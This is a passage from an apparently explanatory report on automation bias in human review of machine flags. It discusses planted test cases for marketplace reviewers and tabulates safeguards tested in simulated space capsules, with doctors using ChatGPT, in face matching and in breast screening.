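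When the students ordered a wrong repair, the capsule's alarm stayed red until they ordered the right one. Reviewers have no such alarm, so a planted case helps them learn only if somebody tells them the answer soon afterwards.

Planted cases could also measure what share of false flags the second reviewer confirms. If the marketplace added 40 known false flags to her queue, each marked as confirmed by a colleague, and she confirmed 32, her rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. The 40 reviews would take her two hours and 40 minutes at four minutes each. The planted cases would also raise the share of false flags in her queue from about 12% to 16%, which might make her slightly more alert to them.

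The planted cases would have to include real thefts as well, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looked like a test. The planted false flags would also have to be as persuasive as the software's real mistakes, because one that anyone could spot would teach reviewers little about cases like the camera seller's.

### The safeguards compared

Few of these safeguards have been tested with two people and a misleading machine output. The table also includes four measures from the earlier experiments with pairs and groups.

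| Safeguard | Setting tested | Effect | Cost | Tested with two reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | Simulated space capsule | More checking of diagnoses; 21% of all participants still accepted a wrong one | Preparing realistic failures | No |
| Practice with unreported faults | Simulated space capsule | Far fewer people missed the first unreported fault; no effect on accepting a wrong diagnosis | Preparing realistic failures | No |
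| One wrong diagnosis early in the session | Simulated space capsule | 4.5% later accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% | No measurable extra time; rejection of correct diagnoses not measured | No |
| 20-hour AI course | Doctors with ChatGPT | Unknown, as all the doctors took it; wrong advice still did harm | 20 hours per person | No |
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Doctors with ChatGPT | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | Three more models must rate each case | No |
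| Imposed accountability | Pilots in simulated flights | No significant effect | Little direct cost | No |
| Richer display of AI advice | AI that was right 75% of the time | People followed it more or less often, but were no better at spotting its errors | Resisting more wrong advice meant rejecting more right advice | No |
| AI verdict on request | Face matching | No significant change in overall accuracy | More errors when the AI was right | No |
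| Decide first, AI verdict only after a disagreement | Face matching | Agreement with wrong verdicts 38%, compared with 28% when always shown | A second decision on about 15% of pairs | No |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Ten sets of existing judgments | About 4.5 points more accurate than AI advice, but 12 points less when the AI was wrong | A second person for 22–49% of cases | Only by recombining separate judgments |
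| Explaining how people come to follow wrong directives | Skitka's simulated flights | 2.59 of 6 wrong directives followed, compared with 3.31 | Crews may also have ignored more correct directives | Yes, half of the crews were pairs |
| Individual feedback | Cymek's simulated chemical plant | Partners found about as many failures each as people working alone | Needs cases with known answers | Yes |
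| Hiding the first reviewer's verdict | Breast screening in England | Second readers stopped 45% of false recalls, compared with 38% | Almost no change in agreement on cancers | Yes, but without a software flag |
| Devil's advocate | Groups predicting reoffending | Small gain in one of four versions | Lower ratings of performance and teamwork | Yes, in groups of two or three |
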